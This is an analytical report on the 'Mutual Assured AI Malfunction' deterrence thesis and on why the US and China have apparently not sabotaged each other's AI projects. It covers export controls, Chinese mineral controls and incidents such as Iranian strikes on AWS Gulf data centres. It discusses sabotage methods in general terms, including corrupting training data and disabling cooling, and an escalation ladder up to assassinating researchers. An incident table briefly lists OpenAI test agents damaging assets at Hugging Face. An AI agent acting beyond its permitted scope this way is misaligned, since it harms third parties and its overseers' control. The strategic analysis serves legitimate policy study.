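# Why the United States and China have not openly threatened or sabotaged each other's AI development

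## The prediction of sabotage and the terms of the debate

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and each government regards the other as its main AI competitor. Since 2022 the rivalry has mostly involved export controls (legal limits on selling chips, chip-making equipment or other inputs to foreign buyers), other trade measures and espionage. As far as the public record shows, neither state has sabotaged the other's AI projects or openly threatened to. In this debate, sabotage means deliberate interference with a rival's training runs, in which AI models learn from data over weeks or months, or with the data centres that hold its AI chips, their power supply, or its AI staff.

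In March 2025 three Americans published "Superintelligence Strategy": Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. It would threaten to sabotage the rival's project, and would carry out the threat if necessary. They named this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and wrote that it already described the position of the AI powers. Nineteen months later, there is still no publicly known case of Washington or Beijing threatening to sabotage the other's AI projects, or actually sabotaging them.

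### How the argument runs

The prediction depends on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all tasks, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches them across a wide variety. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a later defence of the paper, Hendrycks and Khoja explain why one state's sole possession of superintelligence would alarm the others. Superhuman AI scientists and engineers could invent new weapons faster than any rival could counter them, perhaps even defeating a nuclear deterrent. Writers on the subject call this a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines it as the ability to get one's way through every form of power and to keep that position permanently, and adds that fear of it may influence governments even while it remains deeply uncertain whether it is technically possible.

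The leader's good intentions would not remove its rivals' fear. In Hendrycks and Khoja's example, an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful ends would not reassure Russia. Whatever its intentions, the developer might also lose control of the system, which would threaten its allies as much as its enemies.

The most likely path to a large lead, on this account, is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. A gap of a few months between American and Chinese models might otherwise never matter much, but a recursion could let the state that started it first pull far ahead.

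Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that AI projects are easy to disrupt. Frontier training needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres so large and hot that a developer cannot easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is, in their judgement, lax, and the best chips come through fragile supply chains. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but only with time and money that it would rather put into staying ahead. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, agree that rivals can probably see and reach today's projects, because training takes many thousands of advanced chips. But they caution that if a small amount of further training on an existing model were enough to produce a dangerous capability, rivals might get no warning and have no obvious target.

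The prediction is that states will sabotage a rival's AI development if they fear it threatens their survival and they are able to stop it. The leading state would foresee this and hold back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) summarises the expected result as nobody building superintelligence and development slowing on both sides. This would require neither a treaty nor trust.

The paper arranges the possible responses on an escalation ladder, ordered by severity. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* lists the main rungs as covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, kinetic attacks (physical attacks, such as missile strikes) and finally broader hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. Spying sits below all of these. *Against racing to AGI* notes that the paper treats kinetic attack as a last resort. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy gives a longer list in *Crucial Considerations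 in ASI Deterrence*. He puts frequent assassinations of leading researchers between covert sabotage and conventional missile strikes, and nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure above those. He thinks each step up the list is much less likely than the one before. The ladder is partly a way to communicate, because a state that begins with a small cyberattack shows where it draws the line and leaves time to negotiate before anyone fires a missile.

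Escalation would start when a state crossed a rival's red line, meaning it did something the rival had said, or made understood, would bring a response. The paper gives the example of a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. It predicts that a recursion would take months and be visible enough for rivals to interrupt. MIRI points out that an appendix also names certain "critical capabilities", including highly sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology, so it is somewhat unclear where the line lies.

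Part of the prediction is that states will attack projects they perceive as imminent threats to their survival, and years without attacks before such a project appears do not contradict that. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also wrote in the present tense, as if the stand-off were already in force, and this claim is easier to check. It could be true without any attacks, since Barnett and Scher observe that the mere threat of sabotage might be enough to keep progress slow. In that case, fear of foreign attack should be holding developers back, but there is no public sign of it. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, from September 2026, describes China's government and many senior American officials as rejecting calls to slow down at all.

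Delaney has put rough numbers on the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the potential saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American development by at least six months. If it does so, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as proposed. Leaving out the last step, since sabotage can happen whether or not Washington backs down, gives about 42% for sabotage alone. These figures are one analyst's judgements, and he attaches no date to them, but they show that a person can think sabotage fairly likely and still doubt that it would produce a stable stand-off.

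### The prediction and the proposal

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang made two claims, which Delaney notes that some of the replies conflated. The descriptive claim is that states will sabotage, or credibly threaten to sabotage, a rival's bid for superintelligence. The normative claim is that this is the safest path available, and that governments should therefore organise it well. To that end, Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree on ladders of escalation, talk to each other about red lines, accept inspection of data centres, and refrain from fortifying AI projects in ways that a rival would see as a drastic escalation. Delaney points out that someone who favours such a regime should want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and should not want them to have the best cybersecurity, since a rival that can neither monitor nor hack a data centre may attack it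 with missiles instead.

A person can accept one claim and reject the other, for example by expecting sabotage and dreading it, or by thinking it unlikely and wishing that governments would prepare for it. Barnett and Scher think a world of mutual sabotage threats would carry a high risk of war, but they are unsure whether such a world will come about. The record of what the two governments have and have not done bears on the descriptive claim. The normative claim also depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time would help researchers make AI safe, and what the alternatives are, and that record cannot settle those matters. Critics, including Wildeford and Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also dispute the descriptive claim, and Hendrycks and Khoja have replied to them.

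### Deterrence, prevention and secrecy

Deterring a rival means convincing it not to act because the act would fail or bring harm that outweighs the gain. Strategists call the first method denial and the second punishment. Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, a review of a book on deterrence, explains denial with the example of a parked car. Cameras and anti-theft devices make a thief expect less from trying to steal it and look for an easier target. Punishment relies instead on the thief's fear of prison.

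MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial. The threatened loss is the AI project itself, and Hendrycks and Khoja stress that, unlike nuclear deterrence, the scheme does not depend on retaliation. Only the top of the escalation ladder, where a state threatens assets unrelated to AI, looks like punishment. A state can also use deterrence to protect its own projects. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if a foreign state steals its models or attacks its AI infrastructure. That would be deterrence by punishment, and the agenda describes the lack of a clear posture of this kind as a significant gap in American strategy.

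The words "preventive" and "pre-emptive" are more troublesome. The Royal Australian Air Force defines a preventive strike as one that stops an adversary from acquiring the capability to attack, and a pre-emptive strike as a response to an attack that is clearly imminent. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. By the air force's definitions, wrecking a training run would normally be preventive, because the rival has no superintelligence yet and may never use one to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja call it pre-emptive because they treat the pursuit of AI dominance as itself an imminent threat, and possibly an act of war. The choice of word matters because governments find it much easier to justify striking first against an imminent attack than against a rival that may one day grow more powerful. Burdette and Demelash use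 the stricter term, "preventive", in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They ask whether the development of AGI could tempt states into war, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to rivals.

Action can also be overt or covert. A state acknowledges an overt act or intends the victim to know who did it, and it hides a covert act or keeps it deniable. Delaney's examples of covert sabotage include hiring local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage a data centre's connection to the grid. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can work without attribution, because the risk of losing a project deters its owner whoever might be responsible. That seems right as long as the owner recognises the sabotage, because a developer that blames its own engineers will repair the fault and start again.

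### One failed training run

An example shows how these acts differ. Suppose that a Chinese developer spends two months training a new model on tens of thousands of chips, and that the run fails. (The example works just as well with the countries reversed.)

American intelligence may have been reading the developer's internal reports throughout. If so, it knows that the run failed and perhaps why, but its spying did not cause the failure. If American agents had copied the half-trained model, they would have taken a secret from the developer without stopping the run.

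A failure may also result from export controls. If Washington blocks the sale of the best chips, a developer might link together a larger number of weaker ones, and the resulting system might keep breaking down. American policy would have contributed to the failure, but openly and without anyone tampering with the developer's property. An export control therefore does not count as sabotage, however much damage it does.

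In another version, an American cyber unit commits sabotage by getting into the developer's network and corrupting the training data or shutting off the cooling until the chips overheat. The sabotage might be hard to spot, because the run could even finish and leave the developer with a model that behaves unreliably for no reason its engineers can find. If the same unit had gained access to the cooling controls and then waited, it would have been pre-positioning, which means getting hidden access to a rival's networks in peacetime to be able to disrupt them later. The access is the same in both cases, so the victim may have trouble telling a spy from a saboteur who has not yet acted.

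A public threat requires no access. The American president might announce that the United States will disable any Chinese training run above a certain size, and the developer might then cancel its plans, split the run into smaller pieces or move it somewhere harder to find. A threat only has to reach the people it is meant to deter, so a private warning between governments would leave no public trace unless somebody leaked it.

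Large training runs also fail for ordinary reasons such as faulty chips and software errors. An outsider who learns only that a run failed cannot tell whether sabotage or an ordinary fault caused it, and the developer may not know either.

### Would leaders do it?

In a May 2025 research agenda, Barnett and Scher collect about 400 questions under four scenarios for the world's response to advanced AI. One scenario, which they call Threat of Sabotage, closely resembles MAIM. For it to hold, states would need to communicate their red lines to each other, be able to monitor them, and be both able and willing to carry out their threats. Barnett and Scher ask whether world leaders would pursue aggressive sabotage, noting that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation from current relations between the United States and China, and that past sabotage has typically taken place in wartime.

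Their own examples are more mixed than that. The Allies sabotaged Nazi Germany's nuclear programme during the Second World War, but the United States and Israel launched cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme outside open war, and the United States also carried out cyber sabotage in North Korea outside open war. However, neither Iran nor North Korea is a great power, and all three targets were state weapons programmes. In the United States, private companies own the most advanced AI projects, and Barnett and Scher list as a separate open question whether nations have ever sabotaged such projects.

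Six explanations could account for the record so far, and several of them may be true at once:

- Leaders do not believe the premise: they see AI as a contest over technology and wealth, and do not expect a rival's lead to endanger their state's survival.
- Cheaper tools suffice, because export controls, trade measures and spying let each government slow or watch the other at much less risk.
- Retaliation would cost too much, since both states have nuclear weapons and AI infrastructure is so bound up with economic and military power that even a limited attack could look like the start of a war.
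- Sabotage would not work for long, because the victim would rebuild, close the gaps in its defences and perhaps press on harder than before.
- Neither country has reached the trigger, as people still direct the research that produces new models.
- Sabotage has already happened, and the public has not seen it because the attacker hid it, the victim kept quiet, or the victim took it for an accident.

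## Export controls and other trade measures

The two governments use trade measures in public, so their record is evidence on whether easier tools have made sabotage unnecessary. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists the goods that companies may not sell to China without a licence, and decides who gets one. Its policy for reviewing applications matters as much as the list. Under a "presumption of denial" it turns down almost all of them, and under "case-by-case review" it may approve them.

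BIS restricts AI chips mainly based on their total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200, a chip for training and running large AI models, has a TPP of about 16,000. BIS also restricts the machines needed to make such chips, since a country that cannot buy chips may try to make its own.

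Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad can need an American export licence if the factory used certain American technology or equipment to make it. Almost every advanced chip factory uses such technology or equipment, including those of TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the H200 for Nvidia. The rule applies to advanced AI chips wherever they are sent, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the newest controls by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

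### Tightening and loosening since 2022

The United States began restricting sales of chip-making equipment to China as early as 2019, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) widened those limits and added AI chips. The new rule restricted chips that exceeded set limits on both computing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips, and Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which computed quickly but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test, which ended those sales, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work at full speed.

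In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips to almost anywhere in the world. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In April it had required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which halted sales there, but in July it said it would grant licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

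On December 8, 2025, President Trump said he would also allow sales of the much stronger H200, and of a similar chip from AMD, for a 25% fee. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to a TPP of 21,000 (JD Supra, 2026). Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists several conditions, including that exports to China may not exceed half the number of chips that go to American customers for domestic use, and that an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Chips from Taiwan therefore pass through the United States before going to China, and the US government collects its 25% as an import tariff.

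Nvidia sold China very few H200s at first. In February a Commerce Department official told Congress that it had sold none, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May the department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy them. On July 14 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, testified that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters. In the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. In November it said it had stopped these shipments but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

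Washington had been willing to allow far more sales. On November 19 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records that are normally secret. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved 879,000 chips for Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that sellers had asked to ship. Washington's 2025 deal with the United Arab Emirates, by comparison, was for 500,000 advanced chips a year. However, the records still marked the orders for Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Didi as "not shipped", according to Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026).

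### Smuggling and rented chips

Chinese companies have also obtained chips without Washington's approval. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his written testimony for the July hearing, Kessler (2026) described an indictment of three people over a multibillion-dollar scheme to divert servers with advanced chips through Southeast Asia. BIS had raised its total penalties from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but had only 299 enforcement positions and 25 enforcement officials abroad. Kessler asked to more than double both. At the same hearing, Republican congressman Bill Huizenga attacked BIS's guidance on a possible loophole that Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China may have used to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These chips are more advanced than the H200, and Washington has never allowed Nvidia to sell them to China.

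Renting chips abroad was simpler, because a Chinese developer could use a data centre in Malaysia, say, to train its model over the internet without bringing any hardware into China. BIS closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, a small fraction of what a frontier training run uses. BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading chips among them.

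The rule also applies to chips already in place. An owner who later decides to rent them to Chinese companies above the threshold must first get permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, although systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. Because BIS sees a high risk of smuggling in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, it added them to the roughly 40 countries to which exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips. It also made it harder for foreign factories to supply advanced chips designed by Chinese companies, and formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule.

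The effects came quickly. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that TSMC and Samsung halted some shipments to Chinese customers while awaiting licences, and that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million lease of Blackwell chips.

### What China has done

China's main leverage is in minerals. It refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in missiles, electric vehicles and electronics. It is also a major source of gallium and germanium, which go into semiconductors. Since late 2024 it has announced three sets of controls that affect American buyers.

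| Announced | Measure | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Ban on sales to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, with stricter reviews for graphite | Suspended until January 27, 2027, except for US military users and uses |
| April 2025 | Case-by-case licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
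| October 2025 | Controls on five more rare earths, on some processing equipment and battery materials, and on foreign products containing Chinese rare earths | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China's 2024 ban was widely seen as retaliation for President Biden's latest chip controls. China's April 2025 export controls followed President Trump's tariffs. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the October 2025 controls copied an American method by covering goods that foreign factories make with Chinese materials.

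Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in South Korea, and China suspended its harshest measures for a year. In return, Washington held back several tariffs, including an extra one of 100%, according to Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026). When the year ended, Beijing extended the suspensions by only two months, so it could still threaten to reimpose the measures during talks on a longer trade deal.

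Beijing has also kept American chips out. In 2025 its regulators questioned Nvidia about the security of the H20 and discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Beijing now decides on H200 imports case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, but most of the chips Washington allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland. By November around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so Washington had presumably licensed these chips.

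China seems to want to keep people and companies too. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. In January 2026 the commerce ministry began examining whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, complied with China's export laws. The United States also restricts Chinese AI companies. In October 2026 it ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using their products. Beijing condemned the order, as reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

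### How much the controls have slowed China

The effect of the controls is hard to isolate because nobody can observe what China would have done without them. One approach is to compare how much computing power each country has for AI. In 2025 Konstantin Pilz and several co-authors gathered public information on about 500 AI supercomputers. The United States had roughly 75% of the computing power in their data, and China 15%. But the data covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese owners have good reasons not to disclose what they have.

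Another approach is to measure how long Chinese developers take to match American models. Egan points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months after OpenAI released o1, and that the two performed about equally well. This is only one pair of models, and many people believe that DeepSeek used OpenAI's know-how, perhaps by training on o1's outputs (a method called distillation). If so, the four-month gap partly reflects how fast DeepSeek could copy, and chip controls do little to prevent copying.

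In January 2026 the research institute Epoch AI compared American and Chinese models using a broader measure, an index that combined many benchmarks. Since 2023, Chinese models had matched American models' scores after an average of seven months, with delays ranging from four to fourteen months.

A rough calculation suggests that this gap is smaller than one would expect from the difference in compute. Egan cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of capability every eight months. If Chinese developers had a fifth of the compute and equally good algorithms, they would need about 19 months to catch up with a given American model. They take less time, possibly because they devote more of their chips to a few large training runs, learn from American models, or have smuggled and rented chips that the data missed.

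After a classified briefing in April 2026, two Republican committee chairmen said in a House Intelligence Committee statement (2026) that the controls "have strengthened America's advantage in the AI Arms Race", but they published no figures. Chinese experts quoted in the state-run Global Times say that American restrictions will not curb China's progress. But DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's problem was the bans on advanced chips, never money. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers somewhat, but the evidence does not show by how much, and those developers are still only a few months behind.

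### Refusing to sell and causing damage

A state is generally free under international law to decide what it sells and to whom, unless it has agreed otherwise in a treaty, but damaging another country's property can be an unlawful use of force. In 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua by laying mines in its waters and attacking oil installations. The court also ruled that the American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not violate the general rule against intervening in another state's affairs, although it did violate a friendship treaty between the two countries.

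A missile strike on a Chinese data centre would therefore be a use of force, but withholding chips from it would not. A cyberattack that destroyed the centre's cooling system might count as force because of the physical damage, but lawyers disagree about attacks that only corrupt data or interrupt a service.

Trade measures are also easier to undo. BIS publishes its rules, takes comments on many of them and can suspend them, and both governments have paused measures for fixed periods while negotiating. The targeted government knows who imposed a measure and can ask what would persuade them to lift it. A government whose data centre has just burned down may not know who was responsible or what would persuade them to stop, and has to consider whether more attacks are coming.

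Washington worries that even trade measures could raise tensions with Beijing too far. Shepardson and Freifeld report that in 2026 the Commerce Department held off on blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker ChangXin and more than 100 other companies it had flagged as security risks, as the administration tried to avoid an escalation. Sabotage would be more provocative than a blacklist, so the administration has stronger reasons to hold off on it.

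The Chinese government regards the controls as more than a refusal to sell. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, a foreign ministry spokesman calls the November rule "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", the latter meaning that Washington applies American law to companies in other countries. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the same day.

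This objection has some force. Under the November rule, BIS can stop a Malaysian company from renting chips it already owns to a Chinese customer. If BIS refused a licence at the wrong moment, a Chinese developer might lose access to the chips halfway through a training run, which could do about as much damage as sabotage. But the developer would know what had happened and why, and it could look for chips elsewhere. China's public responses to the controls have so far been protests and its own trade measures, which suggests that it does not treat the controls as an attack, even though it calls them coercion.

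### Are controls a substitute for sabotage?

If export controls make sabotage unnecessary, one would expect American officials to value them as a way to stay ahead and to tighten them when companies get around them. Much of the record fits this. The committee chairmen describe the controls as a weapon in an arms race, and BIS has rewritten its rules several times after companies found workarounds. The controls are also cheap for the government, since the enforcement unit's 2026 budget was $122 million. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that Washington make sure American technology does not help China's AI, and separately that it run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Those recommendations would make sense together if Washington were relying on controls for now and keeping intervention as a later option.

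From December 2025, the Trump administration loosened the export controls and offered China much better chips than before. If the controls had made sabotage unnecessary, loosening them should have led US officials to look for other ways to slow China down. There is no public sign that they did, which counts against this explanation.

Trade measures do little to explain why China has not sabotaged American AI projects. American companies design the best chips, so China cannot withhold them from the United States. China's controls on mineral exports could hurt American chip and weapons makers, but it has used them mainly to bargain over tariffs and chip rules, and it suspended the harshest ones after reaching a deal.

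Export controls also work too slowly for the case that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry about most, an intelligence recursion. Controls limit the chips a developer can add next year, but they would do little to stop a recursion already running on the developer's existing chips.

Another reading of the H200 sales is that Washington does not yet regard China's AI as a threat to American survival. The Commerce Department approved 75,000 chips for Alibaba and 150,000 for Tencent, although both are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies. Alibaba's approval covers 100 times as many chips as a foreign data centre may now rent to Chinese companies without a licence. Kessler justified the policy in BIS's announcement by saying that sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", and The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports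 to China* cites three people who say that he pressed his staff to approve them faster. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip", which a president would be unlikely to do if he feared for his country's survival.

There is a reasonable case against this reading. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, and the administration refused to let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that keeping American chips out of China would help Chinese chipmakers. An official who agreed could fear China's AI and still favour limited sales, in the hope of keeping Chinese developers dependent on American hardware.

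Congress also takes a harder line than the White House. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) that China would probably overtake the United States if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely. In January 2026 his committee voted 42–2 for a bill that would let Congress block chip sales to adversaries, despite White House opposition (Roll Call, 2026). The administration's own November rule was a large step back towards restriction. It came days after Huang resigned in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy (Beijing denies trying to spy on him), so political pressure may explain it better than a new view of the danger.

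China's refusal of the H200s may be the more telling evidence. A government that expected the United States to gain a decisive strategic advantage within a few years would urgently want 600,000 of them. Beijing left them in Hong Kong, apparently to protect the market for its own chipmakers, a policy that will take years to produce results. It may also distrust American hardware, and its companies could still rent chips abroad for most of that time, so the refusal does not prove that Beijing is relaxed about American AI. But Beijing seems more likely to be preparing for a long economic and technological contest than expecting a single AI project to decide the outcome soon.

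## Incidents that come closest to sabotage

Covert sabotage may leave no public trace, so the claim that nothing has happened needs checking against the incidents that most resemble it. Four questions help to sort them:

- Was a state behind the incident?
- Did it damage or disrupt AI assets?
- Was the aim to slow AI progress?
- Did whoever was responsible acknowledge it?

An incident counts as state sabotage only if the answers to the first two questions are yes. MAIM predicts sabotage meant to hold back a rival's AI, so an incident fits that prediction only if the answer to the third is also yes. The fourth question separates overt acts from covert ones.

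| Incident | State behind it? | Damage to AI assets? | Aim to slow AI? | Acknowledged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf, 2026 | Yes, Iran | Yes, to cloud data centres that also run AI | Iran gave military reasons and retaliation | Yes |
| Air strike on Sharif University in Tehran, April 2026 | Yes; Iran blames the United States and Israel | Yes, according to the university | The university's president thinks so | The wider bombing campaign, yes; this strike, unclear |
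| Russian and Ukrainian strikes on each other's data centres, 2026 | Yes | Yes, in Russia at least | Apparently not | Unclear |
| Chinese pre-positioning in US infrastructure (Volt Typhoon) | Yes, according to US agencies | None known | Apparently not; the likely purpose is disruption in a war | China denies it in public |
| Theft of Google's AI secrets, 2022–23 | The thief meant to benefit China; no proof that Beijing directed him | No | No, the aim was to copy | No |
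| Attacks on DeepSeek's service, January 2025 | Not shown | Yes, brief disruption | Unknown | No |
| Alleged US hacking of China's time service | Yes, according to China | None known, and not an AI asset | Apparently not | No |
| Alleged backdoors in Nvidia's H20 chip | Not shown | None known | Unknown | Nvidia denies it |
| Trackers in chip shipments | Yes, the United States | No | Indirectly, by enforcing export controls | Not announced; the press reported it |
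| Alleged foreign backing for campaigns against US data centres | Not shown | Delays at most | Unknown | No |
| OpenAI's test agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | No | Yes | No | Yes, by OpenAI |

No incident between the United States and China gets a clear yes on both of the first two questions. The clearest cases of states damaging data centres all come from wars not fought between the two countries.

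### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American forces. Within days, Iran had also hit data centres run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, which serves companies and governments. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* reports that the first strike, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) on March 1, caused sparks and a fire. AWS soon confirmed that drones had struck two of its data centres in the UAE and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider.

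AWS had designed its system to survive the loss of a building. It divides each region into at least three "availability zones" of one or more data centres each. The zones are physically separate but within 100 kilometres of each other, and if one fails, the others are meant to take over its work. But the March strikes knocked out two of the UAE's three zones at once, and AWS's main services for computing, storage and databases failed. Banks, payment systems and delivery apps around the region had outages. In a statement quoted in WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), AWS said the strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and that water used to fight the fires caused more damage.

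On March 23 Amazon told Reuters that drone activity had disrupted its services in Bahrain (Bensinger, *Exclusive-Amazon says AWS's Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity*, 2026). In April a second Bahraini zone failed and the whole region became unavailable. The United States and Iran agreed a ceasefire on April 8, but Amazon expected repairs in the UAE to take several months and stopped billing customers there in the meantime, according to Bug's *Popravak podatkovnih centara u UAE-u i Bahreinu trajat će mjesecima*. After fighting resumed in July, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps said it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Nobody had independently verified the claim when Altawell (2026) covered it in *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*. Satellite images later showed extensive damage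 to an Amazon site there.

In its incident report *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), the database company MongoDB told customers that their systems in Bahrain were down and that it could not move them elsewhere. On September 3 it said the problem was continuing. Twelve days later AWS said it could not restore access to its data centers in Bahrain or to one of its three UAE zones. It had "exhausted every option" for recovering data that customers had not moved out of Bahrain in time, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

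These strikes support the claim by Hendrycks and Khoja that data centres are easy to disrupt. Data centres usually have fences, guards and cameras to keep out people on the ground, but these are no use against drones. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment as saying that destroying some of the chillers can take a whole site offline, so an attacker need not hit the computers. The UAE is now revising its plans for a major AI data centre and may disperse the facilities or put parts of them underground, although that would cost more.

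But losing a data centre for six months would not necessarily set AI back by six months. Amazon has 39 regions, and most of its customers restored their operations in another one. The company plans to spend $220 billion on infrastructure this year, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. A developer in the middle of a large training run would probably suffer more, because it would need to find tens of thousands of linked chips elsewhere while chips are scarce. However, developers save copies of a model as it trains. A developer that kept recent copies at another site would lose chips and time but could resume training from the latest copy.

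### What Iran said it was aiming at

After the first strikes, Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site for supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The Guards gave other reasons for their attacks in Bahrain. In one statement they described an attack as retaliation for assassinations, according to Ynet News' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. In another they said that the Amazon building supplied information to the American army, NDTV reports. They said the July missile strike was a response to an American attack the day before at Darkhovin, where Iran is building a nuclear power plant, according to Exame's *Irã diz ter destruído o principal centro de dados da Amazon* (2026).

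The military reason is plausible. The US military uses AWS, and several news organisations have reported that it used Anthropic's AI model Claude, which runs on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets during the war. Amazon has not commented on Iran's claim, and there is no public evidence on whether the strikes interrupted this work. Even if they did, Iran would have had an ordinary wartime reason to attack a tool its enemy was already using against it, whatever it thought American AI might become.

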